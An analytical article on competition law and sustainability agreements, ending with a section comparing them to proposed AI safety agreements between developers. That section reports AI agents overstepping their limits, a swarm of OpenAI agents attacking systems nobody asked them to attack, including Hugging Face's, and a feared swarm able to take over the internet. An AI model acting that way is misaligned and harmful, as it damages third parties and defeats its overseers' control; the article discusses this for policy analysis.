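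Companies can measure the indirect benefit by asking buyers what they would pay, as ACM's economists did for chicken. The Commission warns that what people say they prefer may differ from what they buy, and that companies should not project their own preferences onto customers. It admits it has little experience of quantifying collective benefits and promises more guidance once it has dealt with real cases.

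The companies must also show that they need to act together. The Commission accepts the first-mover disadvantage as a reason, but describes it more narrowly than the Dutch supermarkets did. In its example, one company pays to make customers aware of a new sustainable product, and rivals then sell their own versions without sharing the cost. An agreement may be necessary in an initial phase to prevent this. If the law already obliges each company to act, an agreement merely to comply is not indispensable. An agreement can be indispensable if it sets a substantially higher standard than the law does, or reaches the goal faster or at lower cost.

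The Commission applies this to a case that closely resembles the washing machine agreement of 2000. Nearly all producers agree to phase out the three least efficient classes, which make up 35% of sales. The average buyer of those machines has to pay at least €40 to €70 extra for a more efficient one, but recovers the money in one to two years through lower electricity and water bills. The agreement qualifies for the exemption, as the 2000 agreement did.

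But the Commission's reasoning has changed. In 2000 it wrote that the gains to society would be enough even if individual buyers did not benefit. Now it counts cleaner air and water only to the extent that buyers share in them, and only where other rules, such as the emissions trading system, have not already dealt with the pollution. It also now refers to appreciable negative effects, whereas in 2000 it found a restriction by object. If it no longer sees a restriction by object, washing machine makers could at least try to rely on *Wouters* in court.

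### Who pays and who benefits

Collective benefits count only if the buyers substantially overlap with the people who benefit, or form part of that group. The buyers' share of those benefits, together with any other benefits they receive, must also make up for the harm. The companies must identify who benefits and prove both points.

The Commission illustrates the rule with fuel and cotton. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit counts. People who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton usually live far from the fields where farmers use less water and fertiliser, so that benefit counts only if the buyers are willing to pay for it. Crowell & Moring's *It's Not Easy Being Green* (2023) therefore warns that companies may struggle to justify an agreement whose benefits do not go directly to their customers.

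The paint makers' agreement leaves buyers €2 a tin worse off, while people along the rivers gain €5 a tin. It can qualify if at least €2 of that gain, or 40%, goes to people who also buy the paint.

Overlap alone does not solve the problem for carbon emissions. Suppose an agreement costs buyers €80 for every tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids, and each tonne avoided is worth €100 to the world. All the buyers benefit, but if they are 1% of the people who benefit, and everyone benefits equally, their share is worth only €1 a tonne. The buyers would break even only if each tonne avoided were worth €8,000 to the world. Badea and colleagues argued that buyers, as part of society, can be fully compensated by their share of a significant reduction in pollution. That works for local pollution, but much less well for harm spread over the whole world.

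Under ACM's 2021 draft, by contrast, a cost of €80 and a benefit of €100 could be enough if the agreement also helped meet an official target.

ACM's argument that the buyers' own demand causes the damage is a serious objection to the Commission's rule. In the cotton example, the benefit of reducing that damage does not count because it occurs elsewhere. This is in tension with the Treaty's principle that the polluter should pay. Galli and Santoni consider that principle part of the context in which authorities must apply competition law, although it does not decide individual cases. However, the overlap rule prevents companies from justifying higher prices with distant benefits that their customers can hardly check. The Commission does not accept an official target as a substitute for compensation.

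### The guidance letters of 2025

Companies with a new kind of agreement can ask the Commission for informal guidance under a notice it revised in October 2022. According to De Brauw (2025), companies seem to have submitted no sustainability plans for almost three years. In July 2025 the Commission issued its first two guidance letters.

One concerned port terminals, where most vehicles that carry containers run on diesel. Battery-electric vehicles cost much more, and one supplier's charging equipment often does not work with another's. Terminal operators, including Maersk's APM Terminals, wanted to buy electric vehicles together and agree on technical specifications. As CDE Almería's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions* explains, this would lower their costs and let suppliers predict demand.

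The Commission had no objection, provided that the operators adopt certain safeguards. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *European Commission issues informal guidance on a sustainability agreement*, each operator must remain free to buy on its own, the demand they pool is capped, and they must strictly limit the exchange of sensitive information. The guidance is valid for five years throughout the European Economic Area.

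The other letter allowed car manufacturers to form a group to negotiate licences for standard-essential patents, which a company must use to make products that comply with a technical standard. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), the Commission acknowledged that the group aimed to make licensing of digital technologies more efficient and so contribute to the EU's decarbonisation goals.

Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* (2025) notes that both groups were open and voluntary, and that both dealt with suppliers or patent owners. Neither plan would take a cheaper product away from consumers. The letters therefore did not test the Commission's rule on collective benefits, and the companies did not need *Wouters*.

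Companies may have made few requests because the new guidelines discourage them from cooperating or because they expect a refusal. In a column published by PYMNTS (2023), a partner at the law firm Van Bael & Bellis wrote that some companies had publicly said the guidelines discouraged them from any cooperation with competitors on sustainability. But companies had already struggled to name blocked projects in the earlier consultation, so there may instead be few agreements that need the Commission's approval.

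### Where lawmakers and other authorities went further

In the agricultural sector, EU lawmakers have dropped the condition that consumers receive a fair share of a sustainability agreement's benefits (Mondaq, *New EU Antitrust Guidelines for Food Agri Sustainability Agreements*). Article 210a of the regulation on agricultural markets exempts certain agreements between farmers and others in the food chain from Article 101. The agreements must aim for higher environmental, climate, animal health or animal welfare standards than the law requires, and every restriction must be indispensable to achieving them.

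This would have changed the assessment of the Chicken of Tomorrow, because the 64 cents a kilo that shoppers stood to lose would not have mattered. The parties would still have had to show that they needed to remove ordinary chicken from the shelves, which ACM doubted.

Like *Wouters*, Article 210a tests an agreement's aim and necessity but does not require compensation. It may permit more than *Wouters*, since Badea and colleagues mention higher prices among the things farmers could receive in exchange for greener methods. Opponents of the *Wouters* route can argue that Article 210a would have been unnecessary if *Wouters* already covered environmental agreements. That does not quite follow, because the Court has since closed *Wouters* to restrictions by object, such as an agreement on higher prices. But Article 210a does support the Commission's view that legislators can decide when buyers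 should pay for a public goal. Legislators did not extend it to living wages or to products such as paint.

Austria amended its competition law in 2021 so that consumers are deemed to receive a fair share of an agreement's benefits if those benefits contribute significantly to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy. Little and colleagues describe this as a presumption that nobody can rebut. Austrian paint makers would not have to show that people along the rivers buy their paint, but they would still have to meet the other conditions.

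However, Austria cannot change Article 101, which also applies if an agreement may appreciably affect trade between member states. The Commission presumes that an agreement between competitors has no such effect if together they hold no more than 5% of any affected market in the EU and their combined yearly EU sales of the products are no more than €40 million. Larger companies that rely on the Austrian rule may therefore still have to comply with Article 101.

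The United Kingdom has more freedom because it has left the EU. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition authority, said in its *Draft Sustainability Guidance document* that it wanted to ensure that competition law does not impede legitimate cooperation that is necessary for environmental sustainability. Its final guidance of October 2023 contains a special rule for agreements that combat climate change. The CMA counts the benefits of these agreements to all UK consumers, whether or not they buy the product. The rule does not cover other environmental agreements, such as one to clean up rivers.

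Companies that operate in several countries have to deal with different national approaches. Greece has a "sandbox" for agreements in the public interest, and Belgium adopted its own guidelines in April 2026. Galli and Santoni argue that these differences discourage cooperation across borders, and propose that the Commission and the national authorities coordinate their guidance through their existing network.

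## Do agreements between companies deliver the public benefit?

Agreements between companies often do not deliver the public benefit, at least where buyers care about an improvement and companies can win customers by offering it. In economic models, competitors who decide together how sustainable to be usually do less than they would as rivals. The case for agreements is stronger where buyers will not pay for the benefit, but companies then have little to gain from a demanding agreement. An agreement that achieves nothing cannot meet the necessity requirement under either the exemption or *Wouters*.

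### Two firms decide how green to be

*Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?* (Schinkel and Spiegel, 2017) models two firms that sell similar products. Each firm first chooses how much to invest in sustainability, such as cleaner production or better animal welfare. After seeing each other's choice, the firms decide how much to produce, and prices then depend on both firms' output.

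The model measures sustainability by what buyers will pay for it. If firm 1 chooses a level of v₁, a unit of its product is worth v₁ more to buyers than a plain version. Its price is

p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

Here a is the general strength of demand, q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' output, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. When γ is near 0 the firms hardly compete, and when it is near 1 buyers see almost no difference between the products. Reaching a level v costs a firm rv²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last, and a higher r raises the cost of every improvement.

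Schinkel and Spiegel compared four arrangements that differ in what the firms decide together. The table applies their formulas to an example with γ = 0.5, r = 2, and a plain product for which buyers would pay at most €100 more than it costs to make. Buyers' surplus is the difference between the most buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay.

| What the firms decide together | Sustainability (€ per unit) | Buyers' surplus (€) | Profit per firm (€) |
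|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1 | 3,878 | 1,850 |
| Sustainability only | 19.0 | 3,401 | 1,905 |
| Output only | 33.3 | 2,963 | 1,852 |
| Both | 20.0 | 2,400 | 2,000 |

Firms that coordinate on sustainability but still compete for sales end up with the least sustainable products. When a firm makes its product greener, it takes some of its extra sales from its rival. A firm deciding alone counts those sales as a gain, but two firms deciding together also count the rival's loss, so they have less reason to make their products greener. In the example, each firm cuts its sustainability spending from €735 to €363 and earns more, while buyers get a worse product and lose surplus.

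Coordinating on output, by contrast, increases sustainability. The firms hold back production, which keeps prices up, so each firm earns more from an improvement and competes harder to offer one. But buyers are worse off, losing almost a quarter of their surplus in the example even though the product is greener.

The four arrangements rank in the same order in the sustainability column for all values of γ and r that the basic model allows, but the effect on buyers varies. Buyers can gain from coordination on output if the products are very similar (γ above about 0.56) and improvements are cheap. However, according to a follow-up paper, *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, firms do not profit from such agreements when buyers gain, so they have no reason to make them.

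Schinkel and Spiegel point out that competition authorities are open to agreements on sustainability but reject those on prices or output, which is the reverse of what would promote sustainability in the model. They conclude that this policy is worse than forbidding both. Companies can hardly use the finding to defend a limit on output under *Wouters*, since the Court has ruled that restrictions by object cannot be justified on that basis.

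In the model, the fair share condition lets the two firms coordinate only if buyers are no worse off. If they coordinate on sustainability, they then have to return to 27.1, the level they would have reached without an agreement, so the agreement does no harm but brings no benefit. If they coordinate on output and the condition binds, as it does in the example, they invest slightly less than rivals would, at 25.4. *Wouters* has no such condition, so a court applying that judgment would have to establish what competition would have achieved. Otherwise it might accept an agreement at 19.0 as an improvement on a plain product.

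### What the result depends on

The two firms in the model can choose any level, whereas most sustainability agreements commit companies to something definite, such as giving up a solvent. A binding commitment to a level of 40 would be greener than 27.1, but it would reduce each firm's profit in the example from €1,850 to €1,536. Firms that care only about profit would not sign unless they had some other reason, such as the threat of a stricter law or a boycott.

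Schinkel and Treuren, in *Corporate Social Responsibility by Joint Agreement*, modelled firms that may value responsible conduct for its own sake as well as for the profit it brings. Buyers again pay more for responsibly made products, and the firms compete with one another. Agreements on how responsible to be weakened both motives, so the firms made less effort than under competition. In this model, good intentions are not enough to make such an agreement work.

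The result can change if one firm's investment also benefits its rival. Buyers may hear that paint has become cleaner without knowing which brands have changed, so every paint maker gets some of the credit. Firms that decide together take the rival's gain into account, which a firm deciding alone would ignore. With γ at 0.5, coordination on sustainability raises investment once more than 25% of the benefit goes to the rival. Above about 37%, it also does better than coordination on output. But a trustworthy label can also solve the problem by showing buyers which firms made the effort, and ACM prefers that kind of solution under its necessity test.

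The advantage of coordinating on output depends on timing. In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, firms invest before they decide how much to sell. In an earlier model by Myles and Hashimzade, which Schinkel and Spiegel discuss, firms choose prices and environmental investments together, and a cartel raises prices and invests less. Which model is more realistic depends on the industry, since a new factory takes years to build while a change of ingredient may take weeks.

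### When buyers will not pay

The most important assumption here is that buyers value the improvement at more than it costs. Schinkel and Spiegel note that firms have no reason to invest if the improvement adds more to the cost of a unit than buyers will pay for it. The paint makers are in that position, because giving up the solvent costs €3 a tin and buyers value the cleaner rivers at €1. When they compete, they make no effort to remove the solvent, so an agreement to remove it cannot reduce that effort.

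The paint makers may have little reason to want such an agreement. Oxera's *When to give the green light to green agreements* uses an example of two companies that can each choose green or "grey" production. If they cannot pass on all their costs and buyers will not pay enough extra, both are likely to earn less when both go green. They are able to coordinate but would rather not, and they can blame competition law for their lack of progress. That would help explain why companies struggled to name blocked projects when the Commission asked for them.

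*Firm Competition and Cooperation with Norm-Based Preferences* (Inderst, Sartzetakis and Xepapadeas, 2023) is more favourable to agreements, because what people will pay can depend on what others buy. ACM's chicken survey supports this, as shoppers were willing to pay markedly less for the less sustainable meat if they expected few others to choose it. This strengthens the supermarkets' argument about first-mover disadvantage, because if all of them drop cheap chicken, fewer shoppers may miss it.

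An agreement might then be needed to start a change but not to maintain it. In a set of slides, Schinkel (2023) suggests that authorities ask whether the agreement would get a stuck industry to change, and whether the industry needs the agreement to sustain that change. If shoppers' habits change for good, a permanent restriction is hard to justify.

Fishing is different because catching less is itself the benefit. Each boat that leaves shrimp in the sea leaves them partly for its competitors, so boats acting alone can exhaust the stock. Schinkel and Spiegel cite an argument by Adler that "conservation cartels" could prevent this, although they would raise prices in the short run. This argument gives an economic reason for ACM's 2026 decision on the shrimp fishers that does not depend on whether shoppers will pay more for sustainable shrimp.

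### The technical report for ACM

In January 2021 ACM and the Greek competition authority published a study they had commissioned on how to measure benefits to society. ACM called it the scientific basis for a more open approach to sustainability agreements. *Technical Report on Sustainability and Competition* (Inderst, Sartzetakis and Xepapadeas, 2021) recommends the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, which economists use in cost-benefit analysis. Under this criterion, a change is an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they do not actually pay the compensation.

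The paint makers' agreement easily meets this criterion, since it produces €6 of benefit per tin for €3. The Commission's fair share rule is stricter because it requires compensation for buyers. Inderst and colleagues defend the weaker criterion by arguing that almost every policy has losers, and that society would miss many improvements if it had to compensate all of them. They treat who gains and who loses as a separate question, and say researchers can still calculate this for policymakers.

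Most of the report explains how to put a value on the environment. ACM had already used several of the methods, such as surveys and shadow prices, to assess the coal and chicken agreements. Economists can also infer a value from what people buy, for example from higher house prices near clean water, or use the price of emission permits.

These methods can give very different answers. Inderst and colleagues warn that carbon values based on permit prices or the cost of cutting emissions are typically much lower than estimates of the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions. An agreement that costs buyers €80 a tonne could therefore pass with one method and fail with another. The report recommends disclosing which value an assessment uses, which helps others check the result but does not show an authority which value is right.

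The report does not address the question that Schinkel and his co-authors ask. Inderst and colleagues state in a footnote that they presume the restriction of competition to be indispensable for the benefits. Their methods can estimate the value of a cleaner river, but they cannot show whether paint makers would have cleaned it up without an agreement, or whether they will do so with one. This omission is not a mistake, because ACM's guidelines had a separate necessity test for this, but it means the report is not evidence that agreements work.

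### A thin green coating

Counting more benefits can also make it easier for companies to greenwash, presenting a small improvement as a large one to justify a restriction. Schinkel warns that the wider the benefits an authority counts, "the thinner the green coating becomes".

In the paint example, if only the buyers' €1 of benefit counts, an agreement that adds €3 to the price would have to clean the rivers three times as well to compensate them. If the full €6 counts, the paint makers could do half the clean-up and still provide €3 of benefit, enough to offset the price increase. They might then remove the solvent from half of their paints and raise the price of all of them.

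Schinkel and Spiegel mention that companies may even invest in sustainability mainly to get permission to restrict competition. An improvement that costs more than buyers will pay loses money on its own, but it may be worth making if it provides a public-interest defence for a profitable restriction.

Schinkel proposes that authorities insist on full compensation for buyers and concentrate on cartels and mergers that cause pollution. This would stop the good paint agreement as well as the half-hearted one. The proportionality test in *Wouters* is another safeguard, because it lets a court ask whether the companies could achieve the same for less than €3. To judge that well, the court needs to know what cleaner paint costs, and the paint makers hold most of that information. Placing the burden of proof on companies, as the Court did in *Tondela*, therefore makes economic sense.

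### Patents for cleaner cars

In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (2023), Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues tested whether competition encourages clean innovation. They counted the patents of 7,060 firms in the car industry in 1998–2002 and 2008–2012. Patents on electric and hydrogen cars and related technology such as batteries counted as clean, and patents on the internal combustion engine as dirty.

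Aghion and colleagues estimated how much each firm's customers cared about the environment, using surveys in 25 countries that asked people whether they would accept higher taxes, pay higher prices or give up income to protect it. They gave more weight to countries where the firm had filed many patents, since these were probably its main markets. They estimated competition from the gap between other firms' prices and costs, so that the firm's own successful patents would not distort the measure.

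At an average level of competition, a one-standard-deviation increase in customers' environmental concern was associated with about 16% more growth in clean patents than in dirty ones. Where competition was one standard deviation stronger, the figure was 20%. Competition by itself had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for fuel prices, environmental policy, industry and country. This fits their theory that firms develop cleaner products to escape price competition, and that this works only if customers care about the environment.

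Aghion and colleagues also calculated that a plausible rise in both concern and competition would increase the share of clean patents by 5.4 percentage points, as much as a 17% rise in fuel prices worldwide would. Greater concern accounts for 5.2 of those points and extra competition for almost none, but the assumed increase in competition was only 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.78 for concern.

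The change between the two periods supports the case for government action. The share of clean patents rose by about 35 percentage points, although people in most of the countries had become less concerned about the environment. Higher fuel prices, including taxes, explain most of the rise, and stricter environmental policy explains nearly all the rest.

The study did not look at agreements between companies, so it offers only indirect evidence against them. Patents also do not guarantee lower emissions. Stronger competition makes cars cheaper, so people may buy and drive more of them, and total pollution can rise as a result in the researchers' model. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that companies need protection from competition to develop cleaner products for customers who want them.

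### Carmakers that agreed to do no more than the law required

In its *Car Emissions* decision of July 2021 (case AT.40178), the Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had agreed between 2009 and 2014 not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

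Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The carmakers removed them by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea, into the exhaust. A car that uses more AdBlue can run cleaner, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies coordinated the sizes of their tanks and how far a car could drive between refills. Each then knew that its rivals would not try to sell a much cleaner car.

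This closely resembles the second row of the table, where firms coordinate on sustainability but still compete for sales. It also shows that a legal minimum can become a maximum if competitors agree to treat it as one. The carmakers evidently thought there was enough competition over cleaner exhaust to be worth preventing, even though cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people other than the driver. One reason may be that drivers cared about how often they had to refill the tank.

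The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction by object, so the decision does not show how much cleaner diesel cars would have been without the agreement. The decision is also weak evidence about sustainability agreements in general, because the carmakers acted in secret and had no environmental aim, unlike companies that openly commit to exceed the legal minimum. In both cases, however, competitors' engineers meet to discuss how clean their products should be, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which kind of agreement will result.

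### Better chicken without the agreement

When ACM examined supermarket chicken again in 2020, nearly all of it exceeded the standard that the Chicken of Tomorrow would have set. ACM found that fast-growing breeds had practically disappeared from the shelves, and that the market share of chicken with an independent welfare label had almost doubled between 2014 and 2018. Its chairman, Martijn Snoep, gave much of the credit to labels that shoppers trusted, such as Better Life.

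The improvement continued. In August 2021 Dutch supermarkets promised that all their fresh chicken would have at least one Better Life star by the end of 2023. Wageningen University & Research's *Five questions about chicken meat in supermarkets* (2021) explains that chickens with one star belong to a slower-growing, more active breed and have more space, daylight and a covered outdoor run. By May 2024, according to Eurogroup for Animals' *Paving the way for higher welfare broiler breeds in the EU* (2024), all fresh chicken in Dutch supermarkets came from higher-welfare production.

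This is strong evidence against the supermarkets' claim that they could improve only if an agreement bound them all, but weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. *Ban on cut-price chicken may lead to successful food transition* (Resource, 2021) reports that Peter van Horne, the poultry economist who had criticised ACM's calculation, expected the animal rights group Wakker Dier's campaign against cut-price chicken to bring about a rapid transition. A supermarket under public attack may change the chicken it sells to protect its reputation, whatever its competitors do. Neither Schinkel and Spiegel's model nor ACM's survey included campaigners.

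The rejected plan may also have had some influence. WUR's *Free range indoor broiler chickens have better welfare on average* used data from 2017 and 2018 on flocks kept under the "Chicken of Tomorrow" housing requirements for Dutch shops. These flocks had better welfare than conventional ones and worse welfare than one-star flocks, although results varied widely within each system. So farmers were producing chicken under the plan's name at least two years after ACM rejected the agreement. Discussing a common standard may have helped supermarkets and farmers even though nobody was bound by it. ACM concluded that companies do not always need to restrict competition to become more sustainable, but sometimes do.

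The success was also limited to fresh chicken sold in supermarkets. WUR reported that 65% of Dutch broilers were still fast-growing in 2020, many of them for export. The agreement would not have covered exports either. Frozen products, soups and restaurant meals could still contain meat from fast-growing broilers.

Better lives for chickens did not necessarily mean a cleaner environment either. One-star chickens live longer, so they need more feed, and WUR's researchers expected each bird to cause more dust. The effect on the climate depended largely on where the soy in the feed came from. Shoppers who looked for a star were choosing better animal welfare. The star did not measure dust or carbon, so supermarkets had much less reason to compete over them.

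## How similar are AI safety agreements to sustainability agreements?

Agreements between AI developers on shared tests or outside inspections have much in common with sustainability agreements, but agreements to slow development have less. Like sustainability agreements, they address harm to people who are not customers. But they limit how fast the product improves, their benefits are very hard to measure, and they could help the leading companies stay ahead. The comparison became a practical question in September 2026, when the head of one of those companies asked the US government to let competitors coordinate on safety.

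### What the developers proposed

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote it because AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

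The essay proposes three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls this "pacing" and says it does not mean halting model training. Anthropic committed on its own to giving evaluators this access.

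Competition law makes the second step difficult. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Amodei wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable" the cooperation, through a standards body or a waiver of antitrust law. The waiver would be narrow. Governments would only have to permit the discussions, not join them.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within a day that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds leading models, wrote "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Three days later OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He did not expect to need a waiver and mentioned airlines as a precedent,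 since they may share sensitive information for safety reasons.

Constantin is right that Europe has no waiver to grant, since the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, but goes too far in saying that the EU's only soft safe harbour for competitors' standards covers sustainability. The Horizontal Guidelines contain a similar list of conditions for ordinary technical standards. Developers can also ask the Commission for informal guidance, but they cannot get a decision that protects them in advance, of the kind the washing machine makers got in 2000.

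### A lawsuit and a divided reaction

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in San Francisco under the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade (*Buist v. Anthropic*). As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

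According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions. They do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. There appears to have been no ruling as of early December 2026. The complaint is weak evidence that an agreement exists, because several companies can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to carry it out. But it shows the legal risk of discussing the pace of development in public.

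European developers were hostile to the proposals. Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reported that on 15 September the French company Mistral accused some competitors of using the moment to strengthen their market position. Three days later, *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reported similar objections from across Europe. Raphael Auphan of the Swiss software company Proton called the proposals "totally self-serving". Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association, thought the debate was irrelevant to European firms because they first needed to catch up.

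EU officials stressed different points. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The next day, 17 September, the EU's top antitrust enforcer argued that competition in AI reduces risk and also spoke about the need to regulate AI companies, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether the collaborations were a problem.

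The view that competition reduces risk only partly fits the economic models of sustainability agreements. If customers want AI agents that stay within their instructions, developers have a reason to compete on that, but they have much less reason to compete on preventing harm to people who never use their products.

Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its own successors. This brings Amodei closer to Don and Loozen, who wanted legislatures to settle such trade-offs.

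### Earlier work on AI and EU competition law

Scholars had studied this kind of cooperation well before the request for a waiver. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers under EU competition law. They wanted developers to find conflicts with the law early and design their cooperation to avoid them.

One of the fourteen comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious and came close to building AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Another is the "windfall clause", under which a developer promises to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

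These two promises raise very different problems, because a company that gives away profits can keep selling the same products at the same prices, while a company that stops competing leaves its customers with one fewer supplier. Whether competition law allows AI safety cooperation therefore depends on the type of cooperation. Hua and Belfield also wrote before the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines and before the Court held that *Wouters* does not apply to restrictions by object, so developers cannot rely on their assessments without checking them against both.

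The same caution applies to the comparison with sustainability agreements, because on several features the answer depends on what the developers agree to do:

| Feature | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Yes, but outsiders can also lose from a slowdown |
| First-mover disadvantage | Disputed, and more plausible for a long slowdown |
| Agreed public standard | Partly for testing, but not for pace |
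| Measurable benefits | Mostly not |
| Overlap between those who pay and those who gain | Yes, more than in many sustainability agreements |
| What the companies restrict | Similar for tests and inspections, but not for pace |
| Incentive to exclude rivals | Disputed, and probably stronger in AI |

### Harm to outsiders

If AI agents attack the internet, much of the damage falls on people who do not use the developer's products. The price of those products does not include this harm, just as the price of paint does not include the river pollution it causes.

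Even critics of the proposal accept much of this. Mistral said the risks had already been clear for months. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* against letting the industry regulate itself, but agrees with Amodei that a commercial race can make serious harm more likely.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explains the harm differently. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an interview in which he said that the American safety debate was a cover for rivals' negligence. If he is right, the obvious remedy is to hold the careless company responsible, which requires no agreement between competitors. Amodei replies that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That suggests a common problem, but it does not prove that companies must act together to solve it.

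One important difference is that outsiders may lose a great deal when AI developers slow down, whereas the people along the rivers lose nothing when paint makers give up a solvent. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A patient who has never paid for an AI model could die because a cure came late. A court or authority that counts benefits to outsiders should therefore also count harm to them.

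### First-mover disadvantage

AI developers can argue, as the Dutch supermarkets did, that a company acting alone loses customers to its rivals. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the incentive to ship products quickly may take priority over investment in safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also starts from the danger that a race between developers poses to responsible AI. Amodei adds that a coordinated strategy would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

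But Anthropic has shown that a company can go first. It admitted evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and within a day OpenAI promised to do the same. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, again without an agreement. Amodei also says that safety helps Anthropic compete for staff. By his account, job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and those companies then become much more interested in it.

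ACM doubted the supermarkets' argument because the supermarkets already competed on animal welfare. By the same reasoning, developers would struggle to show that they need an agreement to admit evaluators.

They have a better case for a long slowdown. Amodei thinks that one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. A company can survive a six-week delay, but it may lose most of its customers if it stops improving its models for a year. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, which suggests that caution is commercially harmful even for a leader.

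An agreement removes this cost only if the important competitors join it. Mensch said that Mistral would not slow down. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also declined to take part, citing liability and competition. Developers in authoritarian countries would stay outside unless governments reached the deal that Amodei proposes as the third step. The Dutch farmers' organisation similarly warned that stricter national rules would move chicken production abroad.

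### An agreed public standard

Many sustainability agreements can point to a standard that the companies did not write, such as a treaty on child labour or a national emissions target. For testing and security, AI developers have something comparable in the EU's AI Act. Article 55 has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. As Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, it requires developers to:

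- test their models for weaknesses using standardised protocols, and document the results
- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack
- report serious incidents without undue delay

Constantin notes that much of what Amodei asks for is already law in Europe. This is true of the testing he wants but not the pacing, since Article 55 does not limit how fast a model may improve. It also does not require companies to give outsiders desks and badges, as Anthropic has promised to do.

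Developers who agreed on a maximum pace would have to choose it themselves. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objects to this. According to Loeve and colleagues, he thinks it is not real regulation if a few large companies decide what counts as dangerous, pick the inspectors and ask for an exemption from competition law. The comparison with sustainability agreements therefore fails for pace, at least until a legislature adopts something like the speed limits that Amodei now proposes.

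Even for testing, an agreement merely to obey Article 55 would not be indispensable under the Commission's guidelines. Developers would need to go substantially further than Article 55 requires, or reach its goals sooner or at lower cost.

### Measurable benefits

ACM's estimates of the value of animal welfare and cleaner air were uncertain, but within limits. The highest estimate of the chicken agreement's value to shoppers was less than three times the lowest.

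An agreement to slow AI down has no such limits. Its main benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that has not happened yet:

benefit = reduction in the probability × damage

Suppose a disaster would cost €300 billion. If the agreement cuts its probability from 2% to 1%, the benefit is €3 billion. If it cuts the probability from 0.2% to 0.1%, the benefit is €300 million. Experts could argue for either figure, and no survey of customers would show who was right. The damage is just as uncertain. Amodei's estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars concerns one kind of attack, and he expects the scale to increase as AI becomes more powerful.

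Even if everyone agreed on the probability of disaster without an agreement, they would still have to estimate how much the agreement would reduce it. That depends on what developers do with the extra time. Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about the dangers of later ones. Today's models are far more useful for safety research. This is a good reason to expect some benefit, but not enough to quantify it.

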